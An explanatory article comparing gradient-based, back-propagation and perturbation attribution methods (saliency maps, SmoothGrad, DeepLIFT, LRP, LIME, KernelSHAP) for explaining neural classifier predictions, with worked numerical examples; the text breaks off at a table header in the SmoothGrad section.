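# Gradient, Back-Propagation and Input-Perturbation Explanations of Neural Classifiers, Compared with LIME and SHAP

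## Explaining a single prediction of a neural classifier

An attribution method explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The parts may be pixels of a photograph, words of a review or columns of a patient's record. Most of these methods date from the 2010s, when neural networks became the standard tool for classifying images and their users found that they could not tell from a network's millions of learned parameters why it gave an input a particular label.

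Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, use a model that predicts flu to illustrate the purpose of explaining a single prediction. A doctor who learns that sneezing and headache raised the prediction, and that the absence of fatigue counted against it, can check those reasons against medical knowledge instead of having to accept or reject the prediction without them. The paper also describes a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the correct label in both the training and validation data. Accuracy figures cannot expose that fault, because the validation data share it, but a list of each input's contribution to the prediction would expose it by including the ID number.

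Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME and the closely related KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), query the classifier on altered copies of the input and fit a simple model to the outputs. The alternatives either send a signal backward through the network, from the output to the input, or hide parts of the input and measure the change in the output directly.

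### The classifier, its score and its gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one number for each possible class. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical neural classifier for images. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Each of the early layers slides small learned filters over the previous layer's output and applies a rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layers combine the results into 1,000 numbers, one per class. A final step, the softmax, turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each number and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

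A classifier computes a number for each class, called the logit, which the softmax then converts to a probability. An attribution method explains a single output number, here called the score, which is usually the logit. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the logit to generate images that maximise a class, because a class's probability can rise merely when the logits of other classes fall. Suppose the logits for dog, cat and ball are 4, 1 and 0. The probability of "dog" is then about 0.94. If only the cat logit changes, dropping to −1, the probability of "dog" rises to about 0.98, although the evidence for a dog has not increased. Ribeiro and colleagues, however, define LIME for the class probability, and Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the probability, so anyone comparing two attributions should first check that both explain the same number.

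The gradient of the score is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that input increases by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Networks are built from simple steps, so a program can compute these slopes with the chain rule, working backward from the output. For example, suppose a network's score is 3 × ReLU(2a − b) and the input is a = 1, b = 1. The ReLU's input is 1, so its output is 1 and the score is 3. Going backward, the score changes by 3 for each unit of change in the ReLU's output. The ReLU's slope is 1 because its input is positive. Multiplying 3 by this slope and by the weights 2 and −1 gives slopes of 6 for a and −3 for b. If the ReLU's input had been negative, its slope would have been 0, and it would have contributed 0 to the slope of every input that feeds into it.

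This procedure is back-propagation. Developers use it in training to find how the network's error depends on its weights, and then adjust the weights. For an explanation, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the input. One backward pass yields all 150,528 slopes, so methods of this kind need little computation. The term "back-propagation method" also covers methods that pass quantities other than slopes backward through the network.

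### Attributions, baselines and completeness

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to one prediction. A feature is any unit that receives a number, such as a pixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels (a superpixel), a token of text or a table column. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) separate attribution from causal analysis, which concerns what would happen if someone intervened on a feature in the world. For example, an attribution can show that a symptom contributed to a model's prediction of a disease, but not whether the symptom has anything to do with the disease.

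For an image, a program arranges the list of numbers in the shape of the image and displays them as a heatmap. Where each pixel has three colour values, it must first reduce three numbers to one. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value, so their maps show strength but not direction. Other methods keep the sign. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats a positive number as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it. The usual colours are red for positive and blue for negative. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, also normalises the values to lie between −1 and 1. If each map is scaled separately, the same deep red in two heatmaps may stand for different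 contributions.

Measuring a feature's contribution requires a case in which the feature is absent. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) start from how people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They represent absence with a reference input called a baseline. They suggest a black image for an image network, and for a text network a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. Other researchers use the average input or a blurred copy of the image. None of these is neutral in every setting. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope slides, warns that covering a patch of tissue with a solid colour creates something that is not tissue, which distorts the attribution.

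With a baseline in place, one can demand that the numbers add up. Write x for the input, x′ for the baseline, f for the score and a1, …, an for the attributions. Completeness is the property

a1 + a2 + … + an = f(x) − f(x′).

If a network scores an image at 7 and the black image at 0, a complete attribution divides exactly 7 among the pixels, with negative shares allowed. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this property most desirable when people use the score as a quantity, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call it summation-to-delta. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, require a version they call local accuracy. Bach and colleagues use the term conservation and require the attributions to add up to the score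 itself.

Completeness alone rules out little, because it is one equation with as many unknowns as there are features, so infinitely many attributions satisfy it (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*). Bach and colleagues construct a deliberately bad one for a linear classifier by dividing the score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. If one feature contributes +3 and another −1, the score is 2, and this rule assigns them 1.5 and 0.5. The total is right, but the second feature gets credit for a score that it lowered. Researchers therefore add further requirements, or test whether an attribution is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model uses. A heatmap can look plausible to people without being faithful. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural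 Networks*, observe that human judges favour explanations close to their own expectations, even when another map follows the network's behaviour more closely.

### What a method needs and what it computes

Explanation methods differ both in the calculation they perform and in the access to the model they require. Introductions often sort them by calculation into two families. The tutorials for PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning framework, distinguish gradient-based algorithms from perturbation-based ones, which alter the input and examine the effect. It is wrong to infer from this that only LIME and SHAP work on any model and that every other method needs access to the inside of the network, because that confuses calculation with access.

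*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines levels of access that fit attribution well. Black-box access lets a person choose inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access opens up the whole system, including its weights, its gradients and its activations (the values that its neurons take on a given input). In a useful intermediate form, the owner lets outsiders run arbitrary computations on a model, including gradients, without letting them copy the weights. A method is model-agnostic if it needs only inputs and outputs. Such a method also runs on models without useful gradients, such as a random forest, whose output changes in steps, so that even full access would not make a gradient method useful.

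Occlusion, which covers one region of the input at a time and records the drop in the score, is model-agnostic in this sense. So is RISE, which hides many regions at random and averages the results. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, the reference table of an attribution library for PyTorch, lists occlusion as applicable to any traditional or neural model and as needing only forward passes. LIME and KernelSHAP also perturb inputs, so the pathology review groups LIME with occlusion and RISE, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) classifies both LIME and SHAP as perturbation methods. Wang and colleagues instead put methods that fit a surrogate model, as LIME and KernelSHAP do but occlusion does not, in a separate category. A surrogate is a simple model, usually linear, fitted to imitate the network near one input, and its coefficients serve as the attribution.

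"SHAP" can refer to a set of ideal values or to any of several methods for approximating them. Lundberg and Lee introduced the values along with several such methods, including the model-agnostic KernelSHAP and Deep SHAP, a back-propagation method adapted from DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues). According to the SHAP library's documentation, its DeepExplainer is an enhanced version of DeepLIFT, and its GradientExplainer extends Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues). Someone who reports having "used SHAP" on a neural network may therefore have used one of the methods that a comparison sets against SHAP. The table separates the values a method aims for from the way it computes them. It also includes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach and colleagues, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of an image network.

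| Method | Access | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, RISE | Outputs only | Scores of inputs with parts hidden, compared or averaged directly |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Outputs only | Coefficients of a surrogate fitted to the outputs for altered inputs |
| Gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM | White-box | Slopes of the score |
| LRP, DeepLIFT | White-box | The score, or its difference from the baseline's, passed back layer by layer |
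| SHAP's DeepExplainer | White-box | DeepLIFT, averaged over many baselines |
| SHAP's GradientExplainer | White-box | Gradients between the input and many baselines, averaged |

The access a method needs, listed in the access column, can rule it out regardless of the quality of its explanations. Casper and colleagues found that, as far as was publicly known in January 2024, outside auditors of proprietary state-of-the-art systems had received black-box access and some documentation. Auditors with only this access cannot compute a gradient.

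### From saliency maps to SHAP

Input-perturbation and gradient explanations both existed by 2013. That year, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and tracked the probability of the correct class to find out whether their network located the object or relied on its surroundings. Simonyan and colleagues published gradient maps the same year, which they called saliency maps, and acknowledged a similar earlier technique for Bayesian classifiers. In July 2015, Bach and colleagues introduced LRP to divide up the score itself, because a gradient only describes how the score would change. LIME, which uses a surrogate model, extended such explanations to any classifier in 2016.

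Three papers from 2017 shaped much of the field as it is today. Shrikumar and colleagues presented DeepLIFT in its full form, and Sundararajan and colleagues presented Integrated Gradients; both methods measure contributions against a baseline. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT, produce explanations of the same additive form, and proposed SHAP as the standard for that class. More methods have appeared since. In a survey that draws on 105 works, 56 of which introduce a method, Sarpong and Commey conclude that none of the methods is free of assumptions.

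### A running example

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both answer a difficulty that a network with two inputs is enough to show. Shrikumar and colleagues use such a network, with one hidden unit:

f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

The input to explain is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). At the baseline, the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so the score is 0. Setting either x1 or x2 alone to 1 lowers the ReLU's input to 0 and raises the score to 1. With both set to 1, the ReLU receives −1 and still returns 0, so the score remains 1. Either feature alone is therefore enough for the full score, just as either of two damning phrases in a film review might be enough to classify it as negative.

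For inputs of zero or more, the score equals x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. A flat region like this, where a feature matters but small changes to it have no effect, is called saturation. The input (1, 1) lies well inside the flat region. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same curve with a single variable, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x goes from 0 to 2, as the sum x1 + x2 does here.

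The right attributions for the two features are not obvious. Removing either one from (1, 1) changes nothing, which suggests 0 for each. Adding either one to (0, 0) produces the whole score, which suggests 1 for each. Neither pair is complete, because complete attributions must add up to the difference between the score and the baseline's, which is 1. The pair (1, 0) does add up to 1, but it favours x1 for no reason, since swapping the two features leaves the function unchanged. Only 0.5 each satisfies both completeness and equal treatment. However, 0.5 each is also the natural attribution for the function (x1 + x2)/2, where each feature supplies half the score and neither is enough alone, so the attributions don't distinguish the two functions.

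## How LIME and KernelSHAP work

For a network with two inputs, four queries cover every case: keeping both inputs, hiding either one, and hiding both. In the running example, f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to such scores to get one number per feature. They differ in how much weight they give each query, and this difference alone can change the attributions in this example from 0.5 each to almost 0.

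### LIME step by step

LIME first divides the input into features that a person can recognise. These are words for a text and superpixels for a photograph. The standard software finds superpixels with a segmentation algorithm called quickshift. In one experiment in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), photographs had about 60 superpixels on average. A text classifier may work with other quantities, such as word embeddings (long lists of numbers that represent words), but LIME still explains its output in terms of words.

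Next, LIME draws random masks. A mask is a list z = (z1, …, zd) with one entry for each of the d features, where 1 means "keep" and 0 means "hide". The image software hides each superpixel independently with probability 1/2. By default, it draws 1,000 masks and fills each hidden superpixel with its own average colour, though there are other ways to fill it. LIME then runs the classifier on each altered input and records the score v(z).

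A coin flip hides about half of the image, so many altered inputs look little like the original. LIME therefore gives each one a weight for its proximity:

π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²).

D(z) is the distance between the mask z and the mask that keeps everything. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for texts and Euclidean distance for images, but the image software uses cosine distance by default.

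Finally, LIME fits the surrogate g(z) = w0 + w1z1 + … + wdzd by minimising the weighted squared error, the sum of π(z) · (v(z) − g(z))² over all sampled masks. The coefficients w1, …, wd are the attributions. Sixty of them would be hard to read, so Ribeiro and colleagues allow only K to be nonzero, with K = 10 in their image example. They pick the K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit those K by least squares. The default image software instead uses ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients a little. Users usually look at the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

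If all four masks in the running example have the same weight, the coefficient of x1 is the average score with x1 kept (1) minus the average with x1 hidden (0.5), which is 0.5. The coefficient of x2 is the same. If the weights are instead 1 for the mask that hides nothing, 0.5 for each mask that hides one feature and 0.1 for the mask that hides both, the best fit gives each feature a coefficient of 0.2. Only the mask that hides both features has a different score, so the coefficients shrink as that mask's weight falls. The two attributions now add up to 0.4 instead of 1, so they are no longer complete.

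The default image kernel, with cosine distance and a width of 0.25, has a much stronger effect. For two features, its weights are about 1, 0.50 and 0.0003. Without the ridge penalty, the attributions drop to roughly 0.001 each, so saturation affects LIME just as it affects a gradient. But two features are an extreme case. With 60 superpixels, nearly every random mask hides around half of them, and most weights lie between a third and two thirds. On a real photograph, the default kernel therefore barely confines the fit to the image's neighbourhood.

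### What the kernel width does to the coefficients

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME returns in the easiest case, a linear model of tabular data. The tabular version of LIME divides each column into quartiles, and the surrogate's only features are whether each sampled value falls into the same quartile as the input's value. With enough samples, each surrogate coefficient settles at a fixed value proportional to the model's slope for that column, so columns that the model doesn't use get zero.

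The factor of proportionality is a problem because it depends on the kernel width and on where the input's value sits within its quartile. Garreau and von Luxburg explained the model 10x1 − 10x2, with eight further columns that had no effect, using 10,000 samples per run and 20 runs. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2, although the model's two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 vanished but that of x1 did not. A user who happened to choose that width would conclude that the model ignores x2. The surrogate's prediction for the input itself is also generally wrong, and taking more samples cannot eliminate the error.

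These results assume normally distributed data, no regularisation, and distances measured between the altered inputs rather than between masks. The value 0.53 therefore has no special meaning for the default software. Still, LIME can miss a feature even when the model is linear, so the model's complexity does not explain the failure. Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled rule for choosing the width.

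For images, Garreau and Mardaoui show that as the width grows, a superpixel's coefficient approaches the average score with it kept minus the average score with it hidden. They apply this to a detector that returns 1 if all pixels of some shape are lit and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets 1. If the segmentation cuts the shape into p pieces, each gets about 1/2^(p−1). Two pieces get 1/2 each, but four get 1/8 each, which adds up to half of the detector's score. A rule that always divides the full score would give the four pieces 1/4 each. The segmentation therefore changes both the size of the attributions and their total for the same detector and image.

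### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published such a rule in 1953, for dividing a joint payoff among players whose contributions depend on who else takes part. In an attribution, the players are the features. The payoff v(S) of a set S is the score when the network receives the features in S and the others are hidden. Write N for the set of all d features and |S| for the number of features in S. The Shapley value of feature i is

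φi = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features of S come before i. One can therefore also compute the value by revealing the features one at a time in a random order, crediting each with the change in score it causes, and averaging over all orders.

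In the running example, x1 and x2 can be added in either order. The first one added raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each feature's contribution averages 0.5 over the two orders.

Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four requirements, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values are complete, so they add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set receive the same value.
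- Null player: a feature that never changes the score receives zero.
- Linearity: the values for the sum of two models are the sums of the values for each.

LIME's coefficients also obey linearity, up to sampling noise and the effect of regularisation, as Garreau and Mardaoui prove for images and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves for text. LIME does not guarantee efficiency (completeness). Lundberg and Lee derive the Shapley value from a slightly different list of properties, whose main addition is consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of features, that feature's attribution must not fall. They prove that any other additive attribution violates completeness, consistency or both.

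They also tested whether people divide credit in this way. In one task, three men win a dollar for each question their best scorer answers correctly, and they answer 5, 4 and 0 correctly. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the first two men split the $4 that either could have won alone and the first keeps the extra dollar. In this task and another about a sickness score, people's answers were much closer to SHAP's than to those of the alternatives, which included LIME. This is evidence that people find the rule fair, but it doesn't show that the rule reveals how a network works. The axioms also take v as given, and researchers disagree about what should replace a hidden feature.

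### KernelSHAP: Shapley values by regression

The sum in Shapley's formula has 2^(d−1) terms per feature. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same values solve a regression of LIME's form, without any penalty on complexity, if the weight of a mask that keeps the set S is

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of different sets of that size. KernelSHAP is this regression.

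When S is empty or contains every feature, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. In practice, the surrogate must reproduce those two scores exactly. This makes w0 = v(∅) and guarantees completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅). With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature or nine has weight 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has weight 0.0014. An almost empty image thus counts as much as an almost intact one, whereas LIME's kernel always gives more weight to masks that keep more features.

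In the running example, the constraints are w0 = 0 and w1 + w2 = 1. Each of the two remaining masks keeps one feature and has a score of 1 and a weight of 0.5, so the closest fit is again w1 = w2 = 0.5. The table compares the three surrogates' predictions with the network's real scores.

| Features kept | Real score | LIME, equal weights | LIME, weights 1, 0.5, 0.1 | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
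| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Only one | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |

KernelSHAP's surrogate is exact when both features are absent or both are present, but this leaves it with an error of 0.5 when only one is present. For the function (x1 + x2)/2, which has the same Shapley values, the surrogate would have no error. The quality of the fit therefore shows a difference between the two functions that the attributions don't show, so it is worth checking when using a surrogate.

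With ten features there are 1,024 masks, and a computer can try them all. With 60 superpixels there are about 10^18, so KernelSHAP has to sample. Each query helps to estimate all the coefficients. In tests on two decision trees, with 200 repetitions at each sample size, Lundberg and Lee found that estimating the coefficients together was more accurate for the same number of queries than estimating each Shapley value separately. *Shapley Values* (2025), a study of how to sample masks, adds that if v is linear in the mask, the result is exact once the sampled masks determine the coefficients. Sampling error arises only where features interact, as x1 and x2 do here.

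### What a user gains, and how the choice of features limits it

Both methods are model-agnostic, so they need no gradients, and they let the user decide what counts as a feature. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation for one post included the header words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", so even a reader who knows nothing about the classifier can see that it relied on words unrelated to either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

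The same freedom limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels can explain why. Superpixels can also hide a reason that is confined to a small area. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 320,000 scanned documents, many of which carry identification codes that reveal their class. When the features were text boxes found by character-recognition software, LIME ranked such a code as the most important region in 15 of 60 sampled images. With superpixels from SLIC, another common segmentation algorithm, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, because SLIC had merged the small code with the background around it.

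A steady fit also does not guarantee steady attributions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) studied the effect of replacing numerical columns with ranges, and found that LIME's attributions changed while the share of variation its surrogate explained stayed essentially constant. So although a poor fit is a warning, a good fit does not show that the choice of features was harmless.

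### Variation between runs

Because both methods sample randomly, two runs on the same model and input can give different explanations. Telnoff and colleagues measured this for LIME by changing only the random masks between runs and comparing the resulting rankings of regions. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.43 for quickshift, 0.79 for SLIC, 0.93 for text boxes and 0.98 for a four-by-four grid. Much of the difference comes from the number of regions, since estimating more coefficients requires more samples. Finer grids were less stable than SLIC. These runs painted hidden regions black and used a non-default kernel, so the ordering of the segmentations is more likely to carry over to other settings than the exact figures.

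LIME's explanations can differ between runs even with many samples. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show two runs on the same photograph, each with 16,384 samples, whose explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4. This index is the number of superpixels that both explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. They attribute the instability to very small sample weights. With straight-line distance, a kernel width of 0.25 and 20 superpixels, a mask that hides half of the superpixels has a weight of about 10^−70. Almost no sample then influences the fit, and the regularisation pulls the coefficients towards zero. They propose drawing masks in proportion to their weights instead of weighting them afterwards, which leads to the same explanation with far fewer samples. However, the effect of a kernel width depends on the distance measure. Under the default cosine distance,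 the same mask has a weight of 0.50, so their diagnosis does not fit the default software.

On tabular data, KernelSHAP's explanations also depend on a random sample of other records, called background rows. It fills hidden columns with values from these rows and averages the scores. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the predictions of a neural network that judges credit risk from ten columns. They kept the trained network fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times per applicant, drawing 100 new background rows each time. The most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two much smaller datasets, it stayed the same in about 96 to 97% of runs.

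The attributions in the credit data changed very little, but several were so close together that small changes reordered the features. This may not matter to an analyst who looks at the values, but it does to an applicant who hears only the main reason for a refusal. Some confident predictions had unstable rankings too. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random rows with a few cluster averages. The runs then agreed much better, but their results were three to eight times further from those obtained with the full training data as background. Agreement between runs is therefore a poor sign of accuracy if every run uses the same approximation.

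### The number of queries, and better estimators

LIME usually needs 1,000 to 10,000 altered inputs per explanation, according to *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026). In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image network of the time. KernelSHAP has to run the model on every mask once per background row. The credit experiment used 1,024 masks and 100 rows, or about 100,000 evaluations per applicant, and a run over 9,000 applicants took around 24 hours on one graphics processor. For decision trees and their ensembles, TreeSHAP avoids this problem by computing SHAP values in polynomial time. Ten TreeSHAP runs on the same input gave identical results in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026).

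For other models, recent work tries to get more from each query. Leverage SHAP (Musco and Witter, 2025) changes which masks the method draws. With ten features, if masks are drawn in proportion to KernelSHAP's kernel, about 20% of them keep one feature and 7% keep five. Leverage SHAP draws every size equally often, about 11% each, and corrects for this with weights in the regression, as *RelShap* (2026) describes. The rule comes from leverage scores, which measure how much a single observation can influence a regression. Musco and Witter proved that the number of masks needed for a given accuracy grows at most slightly faster than linearly with the number of features.

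It is less clear how much Leverage SHAP improves on KernelSHAP. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives sufficient sample sizes that grow as d log⁴ d for KernelSHAP and d log² d for Leverage SHAP. *Adalina* (2026) analyses a variant of KernelSHAP that avoids systematic error and finds the same order of growth with and without leverage sampling. Both results are upper bounds on the number of samples needed, so neither shows which method is better on a particular model. They do suggest that the advantage of Leverage SHAP is limited to logarithmic factors.

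*PolySHAP* (2026) instead adds products of features to the surrogate. In the running example, z1 + z2 − z1z2 reproduces all four scores exactly. Splitting the interaction coefficient of −1 equally between the two features gives each 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is again its Shapley value. The added terms make the regression larger. Sixty superpixels form 1,770 pairs, and the number of masks needed grows with the number of terms.

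Choosing masks better would hardly have helped in the credit experiment, because ten columns allow only 1,024 masks and KernelSHAP could evaluate all of them. The choice of background rows more likely caused the variation. Hwang and colleagues tested a method called "compress then explain", which selects rows that represent the whole dataset instead of drawing them at random. It lowered the share of pairs of runs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0%.

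## Gradients at the input and at the last convolutional layer

Computing a gradient takes one backward pass, while LIME and KernelSHAP need thousands of queries. However, a gradient describes the network only very close to the input. It can be zero for a feature that produced the whole score, and in a deep network it can differ sharply between two images that look the same.

### Saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues begin with a linear classifier, whose score is w1x1 + … + wnxn + b. The size of the weight wi then measures how strongly pixel i influences the score. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but near a given image x* its score is approximately linear:

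f(x) ≈ f(x*) + Σ (∂f/∂xi) · (xi − xi*),

where ∂f/∂xi is the slope of the score for pixel i at x*. A saliency map displays the size of these slopes. Its brightest pixels are the ones that need the smallest change to move the score by a given amount.

Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object. They used the maps to enter the 2013 localisation challenge of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which a program has to name the object and draw a box around it. Their network, trained only on class labels, failed on 46.4% of the test images, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on more than class labels. The maps therefore carry information about where an object is, but the result was partly due to a colour segmentation algorithm, which they added because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

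### Gradient times input

A slope is a rate, whereas a contribution is an amount. In a linear model, feature i contributes wixi to the score, and gradient times input applies the same idea to a network:

ai = xi · ∂f/∂xi.

An early paper on DeepLIFT, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), describes this product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were zero. The method's implicit baseline is therefore all zeros. For any other baseline x′, the first factor becomes xi − x′i.

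For the small network 3 × ReLU(2a − b) at a = 1, b = 1, the slopes were 6 and −3, so the attributions are also 6 and −3, and they add up to the score, 3. The same happens in every ReLU network without biases (constants added inside a layer), because doubling the input of such a network doubles its score. With biases, the sum of the attributions can differ from the score. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, both the output and the attribution are 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the attribution to x is 10.01, and the bias accounts for the remaining −10.

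Multiplying by the input also changes how the heatmap looks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is encoded as 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted. Many networks first subtract the average training image, in which case the pixels that match the average vanish instead. Multiplication also produces a sharp edge wherever the photograph has one, even if the gradient does not, so a heatmap may look crisp only because the photograph is.

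### Saturation

In the running example, the network's function is flat around the input (1, 1), so the gradient is correctly 0 for both x1 and x2. The saliency map and gradient times input therefore both return (0, 0). Neither result reflects that the two features raised the score from 0 to 1, because the gradient doesn't measure what produced the score. KernelSHAP gives each feature 0.5.

The softmax causes a milder form of saturation. With two classes, the slope of the probability p equals p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the logits. At p = 0.9999 that factor is about 0.0001, so every slope almost disappears. But the factor is the same for all pixels, so a heatmap scaled to its own maximum looks normal. Saturation inside the network is worse because it can erase some features and leave others.

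### Why gradient maps look noisy

On a photograph, a saliency map often looks like a rough outline of the object covered in speckle. The speckle comes from the network itself, not from a calculation error. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of input space where the same ReLUs are active. At the border between two regions, a ReLU switches on or off and the slopes jump.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied these jumps in untrained networks with one input and 200 ReLUs per layer. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar slopes in the network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the slopes resembled white noise, so the slope at one input gave almost no information about the slope at the next.

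They explain this by writing the slope as a sum over all routes through the network from input to output. A route contributes only if every ReLU along it is active. Suppose a ReLU that is active for one input has a 1/2 probability of being active for another. A route through L ReLUs that contributes for the first input then contributes for the second with probability 1/2^L, which is about 6 in 100 million for 24 layers. The correlation between the two gradients falls at the same rate.

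Residual networks (ResNets), which add the input of each block of layers to its output, are much less affected. If they also normalise their activations and scale down what each block adds, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. For 100 layers and a scaling factor of 0.1, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7.

This theory covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. The probability of 1/2 also fits two unrelated inputs better than two nearly identical photographs, which activate mostly the same ReLUs. Smilkov and colleagues offer some evidence from a trained network. They gradually added imperceptible noise to one photograph and tracked the slopes of a single pixel. These slopes changed considerably, even compared with the largest slope in the image, while the network classified every version correctly. The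 test covered only one pixel in one photograph, and Smilkov and colleagues leave open the possibility that the scattered bright pixels do matter to the network.

### SmoothGrad

If slopes fluctuate over distances too small to see, an average over the neighbourhood should be more useful than the slope at one point. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

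SG(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + gi).

Here ∇f is the list of slopes, and gi contains one random number for each input value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For Inception v3, Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They had no correct map to compare with, so they judged by eye, including on a random sample of 200 images. Training the network on noisy images as well made the maps even clearer.

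Let F(x) be the model's expected score on a noisy copy of x. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients over such copies, and because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, it estimates the gradient of F. F is a smoothed version of the model, so this gradient belongs to a slightly different model from the one in use.

This holds only if the slopes keep their signs. Consider f(x) = |x| at x = 0, which a network can build as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Half of the noisy copies have a slope of 1 and half have −1. The signed average is 0, which is the slope of the smoothed function at its lowest point. The average of the absolute values is 1, which measures how sensitive the score is around the input, regardless of direction, and is not the slope of F.

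The difference is easy to overlook because people often display gradients without their signs. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer for ImageNet, and suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient, while a bright ball on a dark background has a positive one. A program shows the size of the smoothed model's slopes only if it averages the gradients before taking absolute values.

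*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that signed SmoothGrad is stable when it uses enough samples. If the gradient's length is at most G, the explanations of two inputs differ by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs. More noise (a larger σ) therefore makes the guarantee stronger. The guarantee covers only stability, so a method that returned the same map for every image would also satisfy it.

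In the running example, the output has a slope of 1 with respect to each feature where x1 + x2 is below 1, and 0 elsewhere. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each feature, the sum has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. It falls below 1 in 7.9% of the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad gives each feature an attribution of about 0.08. The table shows the result for other noise levels.

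| Standard deviation of the noise | SmoothGrad attribution of each feature |
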